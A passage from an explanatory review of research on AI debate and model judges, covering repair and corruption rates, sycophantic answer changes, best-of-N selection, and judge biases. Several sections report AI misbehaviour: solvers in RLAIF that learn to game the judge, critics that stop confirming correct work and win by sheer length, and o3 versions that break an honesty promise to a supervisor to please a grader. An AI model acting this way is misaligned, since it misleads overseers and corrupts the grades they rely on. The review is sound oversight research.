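The 0.6 appears in both rates, so it cancels out of the break-even point, which is 64% however often the debater obeys the judge. More obedience only makes the judge's effect larger, whether that effect is helpful or harmful. The break-even point rises only if the judge objects more selectively, the debater tells sound objections from unsound ones, or the replacements get better.

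A sound objection can still make a debater less accurate. In the bridge debate, a judge could rightly object to A's use of the register, and A might respond by switching to the iron bridge, which is the wrong answer. A judge that grades reasonableness will make many such objections, since debaters often give poor arguments for right answers.

### Debate against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested debate without a judge, which provides a baseline for what a judge adds. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks and then debate them, and compared the result with a simple majority vote on the first answers.

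| Method | Answers generated per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting was more accurate and needed at most a third as many answers. Much of Qwen's gap comes from arithmetic, where voting reached 99%, while debate reached 76% after two rounds and 67% after five. Without arithmetic, two-round debate between Qwen copies would roughly match voting (73.4% against 73.2%), while two-round debate between Llama copies would still be 2.5 points behind. Du and colleagues instead found that debate beat voting on arithmetic by almost 13 points, so the result depends on the model and the set-up.

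Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model of how debaters influence one another. Each debater holds a stock of belief in each possible answer and answers at random in proportion to it. A debater with three units of belief in the right answer and two in a wrong one is right 60% of the time. After each round it adds one unit for every answer it reads, including its own. If all five debaters are right 60% of the time, it can expect to read three right answers and two wrong ones, which gives

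(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

A single debate may strengthen or weaken the debater's belief in the right answer, but the average change is zero. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

Voting benefits when the debaters' first answers are independent. If five independent answers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If a debate makes all five debaters agree without raising their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time.

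The theorem leaves out arguments, which are supposed to make debate work. Its debaters only count answers, so a flawless derivation influences them no more than a guess. The real debaters' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which fits the model. But it would also stay flat if good arguments corrected many answers and bad arguments made just as many correct answers wrong.

A judge could break the balance by giving right answers more influence. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal version, in which a program with access to the right answers freezes a debater's answer as soon as it is correct, so each debater's corruption rate is zero. After five rounds, the Qwen copies averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate in the same test. Two realistic versions, which used the majority's answer as a guide instead, reached 75.2% and 75.8%, below the 76.9% for voting without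 debate.

### Counting repairs and corruptions

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) measured both rates directly in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. Three copies of a model answered multiple-choice questions and debated them for three rounds, again without a judge. With GLM-4.6, an open model, the initial majority answer was right on 152 of 200 questions. The debates spoilt 6 of those 152 answers (4%) and repaired 5 of the other 48 (10%), so accuracy fell by half a percentage point. At those rates, debate breaks even at a starting accuracy of 73%, just below the debaters' 76%.

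When most answers start out right, debaters can spoil more answers than they repair, even if they repair a larger share of the wrong ones than they spoil of the right ones. On hard mathematics problems, 93% of the clear majorities among copies of R1-Distill-Llama-8B were right at the start. The copies repaired 28% of the wrong majorities and spoilt 7% of the right ones, which meant 22 answers repaired and 72 spoilt. Overall accuracy still rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, because many questions that began without a majority ended with a right one.

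How often a model changes its answers is a poor guide to whether the changes make it more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

A judge that ends debates early to protect right answers may also stop debaters from correcting wrong ones. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 debates, mostly among small open models, as if each had stopped at the first majority. This prevented 251 corruptions but also 804 repairs, and accuracy fell by 8.5 points. A more selective rule acted only when the majority changed in the first round. On a separate set of debates with many corruptions, it prevented 74 corruptions and 56 repairs.

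Debaters would correct some errors without any feedback, because they get another try. In another test, each copy revised its answer after rereading only its own previous response. Across 12 settings, this was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate, but much of the gap came from ties. When ties got the credit that a random choice would earn, debate ranged from 1.6 points more accurate to 0.4 points less accurate. A fair test of a judge therefore needs a control group of debaters who answer again without the judge's feedback.

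### When the judge picks the answer

The November 2026 study by Bilgin and colleagues compares debates with and without a judge, but the judge mainly chooses between answers. If the debaters disagree after the first round, the judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each argument and averages the scores of the debaters behind each answer. It does the same after a second round. An answer that ranks first both times wins. Otherwise, a majority rule decides. The debaters' prompt doesn't include the scores, so the experiment tests the judge's choice rather than the debaters' response to feedback.

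The table gives accuracy on 100 general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark with three debaters, averaged over five runs. Tokens per question are in brackets.

| Debaters | One model | First majority | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 55.0% (269) | 60.4% (1,393) | 67.2% (1,309) |
| Llama-3.1 | 69.4% (323) | 72.2% (710) | 72.6% (1,960) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 71.6% (287) | 74.2% (411) | 74.6% (636) |
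| GPT-5-mini | 90.8% (550) | 91.2% (1,369) | 91.2% (1,423) |

The judge's advantage over the first majority falls from 6.8 points for the weakest debaters to zero when GPT-5-mini judges copies of itself. Even the large gain for Phi-4 has little practical value on these questions, because anyone who can use GPT-5-mini as a judge can ask it directly and get 90.8% accuracy using 550 tokens.

On questions about legal contracts, debate with a judge made the stronger debaters less accurate. GPT-5-mini scored 83.4% alone and 80.2% in a judged debate, which used almost three times as many tokens. Qwen-2.5 fell from 72.8% to 70.8%.

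Bilgin and colleagues also tested a cheaper rule that needs no judge. Stance entropy measures how widely the debaters' answers are spread:

entropy = −sum of (share × log₂ share) over all answers.

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when the answers are spread evenly over four options. The debate stops when the entropy falls below

maximum entropy × (1 − e^(−0.14 × number of debaters)).

For three debaters and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. For seven debaters, the threshold is 1.25, so a five-to-two split, with an entropy of 0.86, ends the debate.

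With seven debaters and ten-option questions, the entropy rule came within 0.4 points of the judge for Phi-4, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 and used 31% to 66% fewer tokens. The rule does not distinguish a correct consensus from an incorrect one, but in these debates the judge's grades added almost no information beyond a count of the answers.

### Debaters under false criticism

Other experiments hold the judge's objection constant and measure how the debater responds. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a small Qwen model and a small Llama model faced the same kinds of pushback whether they were right or wrong. They abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers, respectively, but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. At those rates, criticizing every answer would improve accuracy only for a model that was initially right less than about a quarter of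 the time.

*Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models. Its "hypercritical" judge isn't given the correct answers, so it objects to every answer. In one version, it supports its objections with invented studies and statistics. The answering model was instructed to assess the feedback critically and revise only when warranted. The table covers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The accuracies and repair rates come from the paper, and the corruption rates and break-even points are calculated using Chang's identity.

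| Model | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Corruption rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 23% | 54% | 30% | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38% | 25% | 65% | 28% | −9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 31% | 63% | 33% | −10.2 |
| o3-mini | 70% | 42% | 26% | 62% | −5.3 |
| o4-mini | 69% | 32% | 16% | 67% | −1.0 |

Every model started above its break-even accuracy, the level at which corrected errors and new errors would balance, so every model became less accurate. The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones than the others did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by twice as many points as o3-mini's, even though GPT-4o started with many more errors to correct.

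A judge that objects to everything gives no information about which answers are wrong, so these figures describe the debaters more than any judge someone would choose to use. Whether feedback helps depends on how selectively the judge objects. If a judge objected to 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and GPT-4o reacted to each objection as it did here, GPT-4o's repair rate would be 22% and its corruption rate 13%. Its accuracy would rise by almost 7 points instead of falling by 10.

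A more capable judge's mistakes can do more harm. On easier science questions, Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when a copy of itself played the hypercritical judge, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 did. When the criticism was repeated over four rounds, GPT-4o and Qwen often alternated between right and wrong answers, as if each objection were a reason to switch. This pattern wasn't common in o4-mini.

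Newer models resist wrong criticism better. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models with complaints from simulated users. Complaints differ from a judge's grades, but in both cases the model must decide whether to revise its work. After a mistaken complaint, Gemini 3.5 Flash spoilt all 15 of the acceptable reports it was reviewing, while Gemini 4.0 Argon spoilt none. On very hard exam questions, the weakest model lost 70% of its right answers after criticism, compared with 7.5% for Argon. Argon still reversed about one in ten correct assessments of computer code.

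Telling a model to stand firm isn't a good remedy, because the model then rejects valid corrections too. Bui instead had the models write down their main claims, the evidence for each and their confidence before they read the complaint. The table combines all five models' results on the reports.

| Method | Acceptable reports spoilt | Flawed reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
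| Record written after reading the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before reading the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The early record moves the break-even point from 64% to 88%. It helps because the models keep the work they have checked while still accepting almost all valid corrections. A debater could write such a record before each round. But the mistaken complaints were mostly short and vague, and a judge's mistaken critique may be long and detailed, which would make it harder to dismiss.

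### Wrong feedback and no feedback

A study needs a condition without feedback to show whether bad feedback is worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) compared good, bad and no feedback for models that could search a collection of pages or use a calculator. The researchers changed only what the tool returned. In the table, F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer.

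| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several pages, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| The same task, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| School mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 83% | 52% | 14% |

Models scored far lower with misleading search results than with none. On the first task, Qwen scored only 9.5 even when the wrong pages were on a related topic. It scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, so a single bad result did limited damage. Some of the lowest scores may come from models that kept searching until they reached the eight-step limit, without relying on the wrong page.

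A judge's opinion probably influences a model less than a tool's result does, so the effects in debate should be smaller than those in the table. A model calls a tool to get a fact it lacks, before it has an answer to defend, whereas a judge comments on an answer the debater has already given and often adds no new fact.

The limits on repair are more likely to carry over to debate. Zhang and colleagues had a program reject search results that changed when it repeated the query. This helped only when the model could answer well without search results, and it made Llama-3.1-8B worse. Likewise, a debater that ignores a bad judge still has only its own first answer, which helps little if that answer is usually wrong. Qwen also expressed more doubt in the runs that failed, so a debater that sounds sceptical of the judge may follow it anyway.

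### Scores, verdicts and critiques

Feedback can be a bare score, a verdict that the answer is wrong, a critique that names the faulty step, or a critique that supplies evidence. None of these studies compares all four with the same debaters and questions. None gives debaters only a score, so any claim about the effect of returning "4 out of 10" is a guess. A low score might act like a weaker form of the verdict that the answer is wrong, since it suggests a problem without giving the debater anything to check.

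Even small differences in how a verdict is worded matter. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled tests on eleven frontier models, using scripted replies that either asserted the opposite answer or challenged the model without asserting one. The models that best resisted one kind of reply weren't reliably the best at resisting the other. A debater that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may still change it when the judge names a different winner.

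*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which tested models on problems about cause and effect, comes closest to directly comparing a challenge with a critique. Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 20% of its right answers, while some other models abandoned none. No model abandoned many right answers when given a critique of the structure of its reasoning. In a further test with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4 Turbo, the critique made models abandon right answers only when it included a sentence telling them they had previously been wrong. This suggests that a judge should describe the suspected fault without saying that the debater is wrong. However, each model's rate is based on only 20 right answers, so the true rate for GPT-5.2 could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

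Naming the faulty step also helps a debater correct it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models were better at correcting a mistake someone had pointed out than at finding one themselves. But a judge can only help this way if it finds the right step, and the models Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested were poor at deciding which objections mattered.

Evidence makes feedback more persuasive whether or not the feedback is right. Ming and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on the easier science questions let readers compare a plain verdict with one backed by invented evidence.

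| Feedback | Final accuracy (96.5% before) | Repair rate | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without evidence | 76.0% | 63% | 24% |
| Verdict with invented studies and statistics | 54.6% | 58% | 46% |

The invented evidence nearly doubled the corruption rate and did nothing for repairs. (GPT-4o had few wrong answers on these questions, so the repair rates are imprecise.)

Real evidence can mislead models too. In another test, the judge quoted web pages that supported a wrong answer, and most of the models lost more than half their accuracy. The test was deliberately hard and included only questions for which a search had found such evidence three times in a row. One question was which product manufacturers can make from petroleum, and the expected answer was plastic bottles. The judge argued for aluminium cans, citing a refinery that turns crude oil into a material for aluminium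 smelters. The claim about the refinery is true, but the benchmark marks a model wrong if it switches to cans.

Ming and colleagues didn't test a judge that uses genuine evidence mainly against wrong answers. A useful comparison would give debaters the same mix of sound and mistaken objections in all four forms, and count how often debaters correct a wrong answer and how often they abandon a right one under each form.

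## What happens when debaters adapt to the judge?

A debater with a low score can improve its argument, or it can write whatever this particular judge happens to reward. The more chances a debater has to adapt, the more the difference matters. Adaptation takes three forms:

- The debater sees its score and revises within one debate. The model itself doesn't change, so whatever it worked out about the judge disappears when the debate ends.
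- A program collects many drafts from the debater and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection.
- Developers train the model on the judge's verdicts, which makes arguments like the winning ones more likely in every later debate.

Revising arguments during a debate gives debaters the least opportunity to adapt to the judge, because a debate has only a few rounds. But some systems, such as CHAL, show the debater how to raise its score.

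### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

Suppose a debater's drafts differ in true quality, and the judge makes random errors:

score = quality + error.

This example assumes that draft quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. The best of 16 drafts is then on average 1.77 standard deviations better than the average draft. A perfect judge would always pick the best draft and so raise quality by that amount.

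The noisy judge picks the draft with the highest score, which is partly due to lucky errors. Its scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so the true gain averages 1.25. This is still 71% of the possible improvement, but the winning score overstates it by a factor of two.

Now suppose the judge also gives points for style, such as sounding confident or adding citations, and that style does nothing for quality. The gain becomes

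1.77 × covariance of quality and score / standard deviation of the score.

| Variation in score due to style | Correlation of style with quality | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.25 |
| As much as quality | 0 | 1.02 |
| Twice as much as quality | 0 | 0.72 |
| Twice as much as quality | −0.5 | 0 |
| Twice as much as quality | −0.7 | −0.39 |

Style that is unrelated to quality reduces the gain but can't eliminate it. The gain disappears when adding style lowers quality, for instance when a debater with a word limit drops a step of its reasoning to fit in another citation. In the last row, choosing a draft at random would be better than choosing the highest-scoring one. Yet the winning score there averages 3.16, well above the 2.50 in the first row, so anyone who looked only at the scores would think the arguments had improved.

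Training can add the rewarded style to every draft, even a style so unusual that it would never appear among the 16 drafts that selection has to choose from.

### Why competition can favour the truth

In a debate, both debaters adapt to the judge. The best-known evidence that this can make persuasion useful is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge read the arguments but not the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

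The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 selection.

| Help for the judge | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

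Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters and consultants were by using different models and different amounts of selection. The judge was more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

The arithmetic helps to explain this. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which put Bradley-Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale. If the debater with the right answer has a rating advantage of G points, then

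judge's accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−G / 400)).

If the debater arguing for the correct answer has a 200-point advantage in persuasiveness, the judge picks that answer 76% of the time. If both debaters become 300 points more persuasive, the judge's accuracy stays the same because the gap between them hasn't changed. Accuracy rises only if greater persuasiveness helps the correct side more, as it did for these stories.

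A consultant has no opponent to offset its skill. If it convinces the judge 90% of the time when right and 70% of the time when wrong, the judge is correct in (90 + 30) / 2 = 60% of cases. Accuracy has to approach 50% as the consultant's win rate approaches 100%, so some of the decline in consultancy results from how accuracy is calculated.

Researchers next trained debaters instead of selecting their drafts. Earlier attempts had not significantly improved judges' accuracy, but in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained by debating copies of themselves raised it by about 4 percentage points, again with a text hidden from the judge. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, did not produce a similar gain.

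These results depend on the set-up. Because the judge can't see the story, every accurate quotation gives it new information. The opponent has read the same story and can quote the passage that exposes a falsehood. The verification program stops debaters from making up quotations. Without it, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its own answer was right.

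A verified quotation is also unusually good evidence in a debate about a story, because the text determines what happens in the plot. In the bridge debate, by contrast, the program would verify B's quotation of "1852" even though the date is a misprint.

### When the judge can see the evidence

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. "Scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The study used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and mostly weaker models as judges.

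Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering the question alone. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, though less than in earlier studies.

In another version, the arguing model chose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. When the model faced an opponent, the judge accepted correct answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

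The 2024 experiments with assigned answers had a weakness that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed this handicap in their May 2026 study by having a model solve a problem and defend its own solution, either alone or against a critic that was free to agree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

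| Task | Debaters | Judge | Improvement in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The first result shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the two smallest differences were not statistically significant. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave almost all the benefit with less computation.

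In a June update that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the condition differently: the judge has to be above a certain level of ability. This account implies using a better judge, whereas the other implies using a better critic. The three code pairings can't show which is right, because the judge that benefited was also the best of the three at solving the problems itself.

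The most recent comparison of human and model judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), is less favorable to models. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters had no hidden text to quote. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the technology.

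Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 judgments) to 57.6% (53 of 92), while consultancy left it at about 50%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. With so few judgments, the true final accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

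Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. In groups made up of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. The judges were persuading one another, so the result doesn't show which debaters would win. It does suggest that the right side's advantage, which Khan and colleagues found with verified quotations, may not hold in other settings. Where the wrong side has the advantage, making all debaters more persuasive could make judges less accurate.

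### From selecting drafts to training on verdicts

Most of these studies test whether the judge picks the right side. Anyone who adapts a debater to a judge also needs to know whether the debater's own answers improve.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 with best-of-N selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal mathematics and grid puzzles, and a weaker open model scored them. From one such pool, the researchers could calculate the effect of any amount of selection. If solutions are ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest (50), the chance that the best of n random draws is the one at rank k is

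(k / 50)^n − ((k − 1) / 50)^n.

With ten draws, the solution with the highest score wins 18% of the time.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score improved accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, however, the selected solutions convinced the judge more often and were correct less often, as in the last row of the style table. Showing the judge a critique of each solution mostly fixed this. A rebuttal round helped further on programming and the puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal mathematics. The sample of problems is small, and the judge had to answer in a single token without reasoning, which probably made it easier to mislead.

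Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its main danger is reward hacking, where the trained model raises its reward by exploiting the grader's errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

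When the judge was the only check, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to mathematics. The judge's written reviews also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The table gives peak accuracy on problems that the solver hadn't trained on.

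| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45.

The two-point gain is modest. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Outside mathematics, developers often don't have the correct answers they would need to detect a drop in accuracy, so they can't stop training when accuracy peaks.

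In the same paper, the solver learned to exploit a pairwise judge, which chose between two solutions, faster than a judge that graded a single solution.

Another test used only a fifth of the training problems. The model trained on correct answers then did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap in reward was smaller for the models trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, since each problem needs its own mathematics. A judge may have the same weakness on every question, so a persuasive habit learned on one topic could work on many others.

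Mathematics is a favourable case, because a solution contains steps that a critic can show to be wrong. On questions with no agreed answer, a debater would learn little from the verdicts except what the judge likes. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges of such questions weighed presentation as well as the quality of reasoning.

### Training the critic as well

In the mathematics experiment, one model learned to be both solver and critic. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. Training both roles together seems to have been essential. In preliminary tests, using a critic that didn't learn gave no better results than using no critic.

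This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's results, in which a critic that was only prompted worked about as well as one whose critiques had also gone through selection. The results probably differ because the solvers were under different amounts of pressure. Selection picks among solutions the model already writes, which an ordinary critic can handle, but a trained solver can move on to errors that a fixed critic no longer catches. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimising the critic may start to help only when the solver has learned to get past an ordinary one.

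The critic adapts to the judge too. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but doing so lowered its reward, and by late in training it rarely did. Without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

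In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make the critic honest by rewarding it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking a solution or defending it. The critic improved slowly, even though a version trained only to classify solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so. Persuading a judge of the correct verdict evidently takes a different skill from recognizing it.

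A debater's reply can partly compensate for a weak judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to 50 words, a critique alone no longer kept it reliable for long. Letting the solver answer the critique raised accuracy almost to that of the normal judge with a critique. The extra round did not improve the arguments, though, because the solver and the critic both relied more on emphatic language than on mathematics.

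A different approach pays the critic for helping. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduce ECHO, which trains a critic alongside an agent that does tasks such as online shopping and simulated housework. The agent makes an attempt and receives a score, the critic diagnoses what went wrong, and the agent tries again. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the critic's reward is

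ln((1 − first score + η) / (1 − second score + η)),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward is negative if the second attempt is worse. It also favours late improvements, which are harder to achieve. With η close to 0, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 12 times as much as one from 0.10 to 0.15.

Across four sets of tasks, training with ECHO instead of standard training without a critic raised one small Qwen model's average score from 70.6 to 77.9 and another's from 74.1 to 79.0. When the researchers froze the critic, its advice became less useful as the agent improved, because the agent no longer made the mistakes the critic could identify.

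ECHO's critic is not rewarded for attacking good work, so it is a more attractive template for debate feedback than a critic rewarded for every rejection. However, its reward is only as reliable as the scores behind it. In a shopping task, a program can check whether the agent bought the right item. If a model judge supplied both scores, the critic and the agent would both be rewarded for misleading it, and no opponent would be rewarded for objecting.

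### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also teach a model to seek approval from graders in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues its developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

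The researchers separated the grader's wishes from the company leaders' wishes by changing what models believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no such descriptions to imitate. Any difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose wishes the model follows.

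The main test used versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different points in one training run. Each had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
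| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. When documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it became mostly honest, although the same documents said that the company's leaders cared more about finishing the task. In coding tests on neutral matters of style, the later versions also sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and company leaders. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

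The models in these experiments weren't debating or using arguments to persuade a judge. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that a released model would get, so the percentages don't predict how often a debater would mislead its judge.

The results still matter for debate, because the models' beliefs about the grader were enough to make them adapt, even though they never saw a score. Chang's systems mostly keep scores from debaters, which prevents debaters from revising in response to a particular number, but a model could still write for the kind of judge it expects. MACI gives its debaters the thresholds their arguments have to pass, so they know more precisely what to expect from the judge.

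To test whether a debater adapts to the judge, researchers could train one copy of it to believe that the judge rewards long lists of sources while users want only the decisive one. They could train a second copy to believe that users want the long lists and the judge rewards citing only the decisive source. If the first copy cited more sources than the second, a high evidence score for that debater would partly reflect its beliefs about the judge.

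## How can a judge be made more dependable, and how should it be tested?

Debaters that adapt to a judge will tend to find its weaknesses, so developers should remove as many as they can beforehand. Most known remedies address a single weakness, and several have side effects.

### Other families, hidden names and both orders

A judge from a different model family than the debaters is less likely to reward text that resembles its own. All four families that Awuni and colleagues tested did better with a judge of their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Other mixes of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight. Using a judge from another family has little downside unless the best available judge belongs to a debater's family.

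The judge also shouldn't know which model wrote an argument. Popov (2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*) had three current models rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, which could name a person, a model or nobody. The average effect was small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 points. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's average ratings for the same book extract differed by 0.85 points between two filenames. That would be 0.085 on MACI's scale, more than the typical gap between the two sides in the debates where a new judge changed the winner.

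The direction of the effect also varied. Sonnet rated an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but rated the book extract 0.56 points lower. A fixed correction can't cancel a bias that changes direction, so the name has to be removed. An earlier study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), found that false labels moved quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points and choices of the best text by up to 50. Current judges may be less sensitive to labels, although the two studies used different texts.

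A label can change a judge's ratings even if it doesn't name a model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. They rated sets labelled as their own about 0.4 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of the sets' actual source.

Debaters respond to such labels too. *When Identity Skews Debate* reports that when two copies of Qwen-32B disagreed and labels showed whose answer was whose, a copy adopted the other's answer more often than it kept its own, by 61 percentage points. Without the labels, the difference was 2 points. Removing the labels makes debaters less deferential, but not necessarily more accurate.

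Hiding names has limits, because an argument's style can still reveal its author and a judge needs the names of cited sources to assess their credibility. One compromise is to have the judge grade the logic with source names hidden and the evidence with them visible.

The usual remedy for order bias in a judge that compares two arguments is to run both orders and average the verdicts. This doubles the number of model calls. It also produces a tie whenever swapping the order reverses the verdict, even if the judge had a weak but real preference. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55% of comparisons ended in such ties. The share would be far lower with the 2026 judges whose verdicts barely depend on order. A judge that reads one argument at a time doesn't need the remedy.

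### Opening sources and checking claims separately

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges a fact-checking tool. The tool splits an answer into single factual statements, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for it. The researchers planted errors in one of two long factual answers and had the judges choose between them.

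| GPT-4o's prompt | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better text | 63% | 81% |
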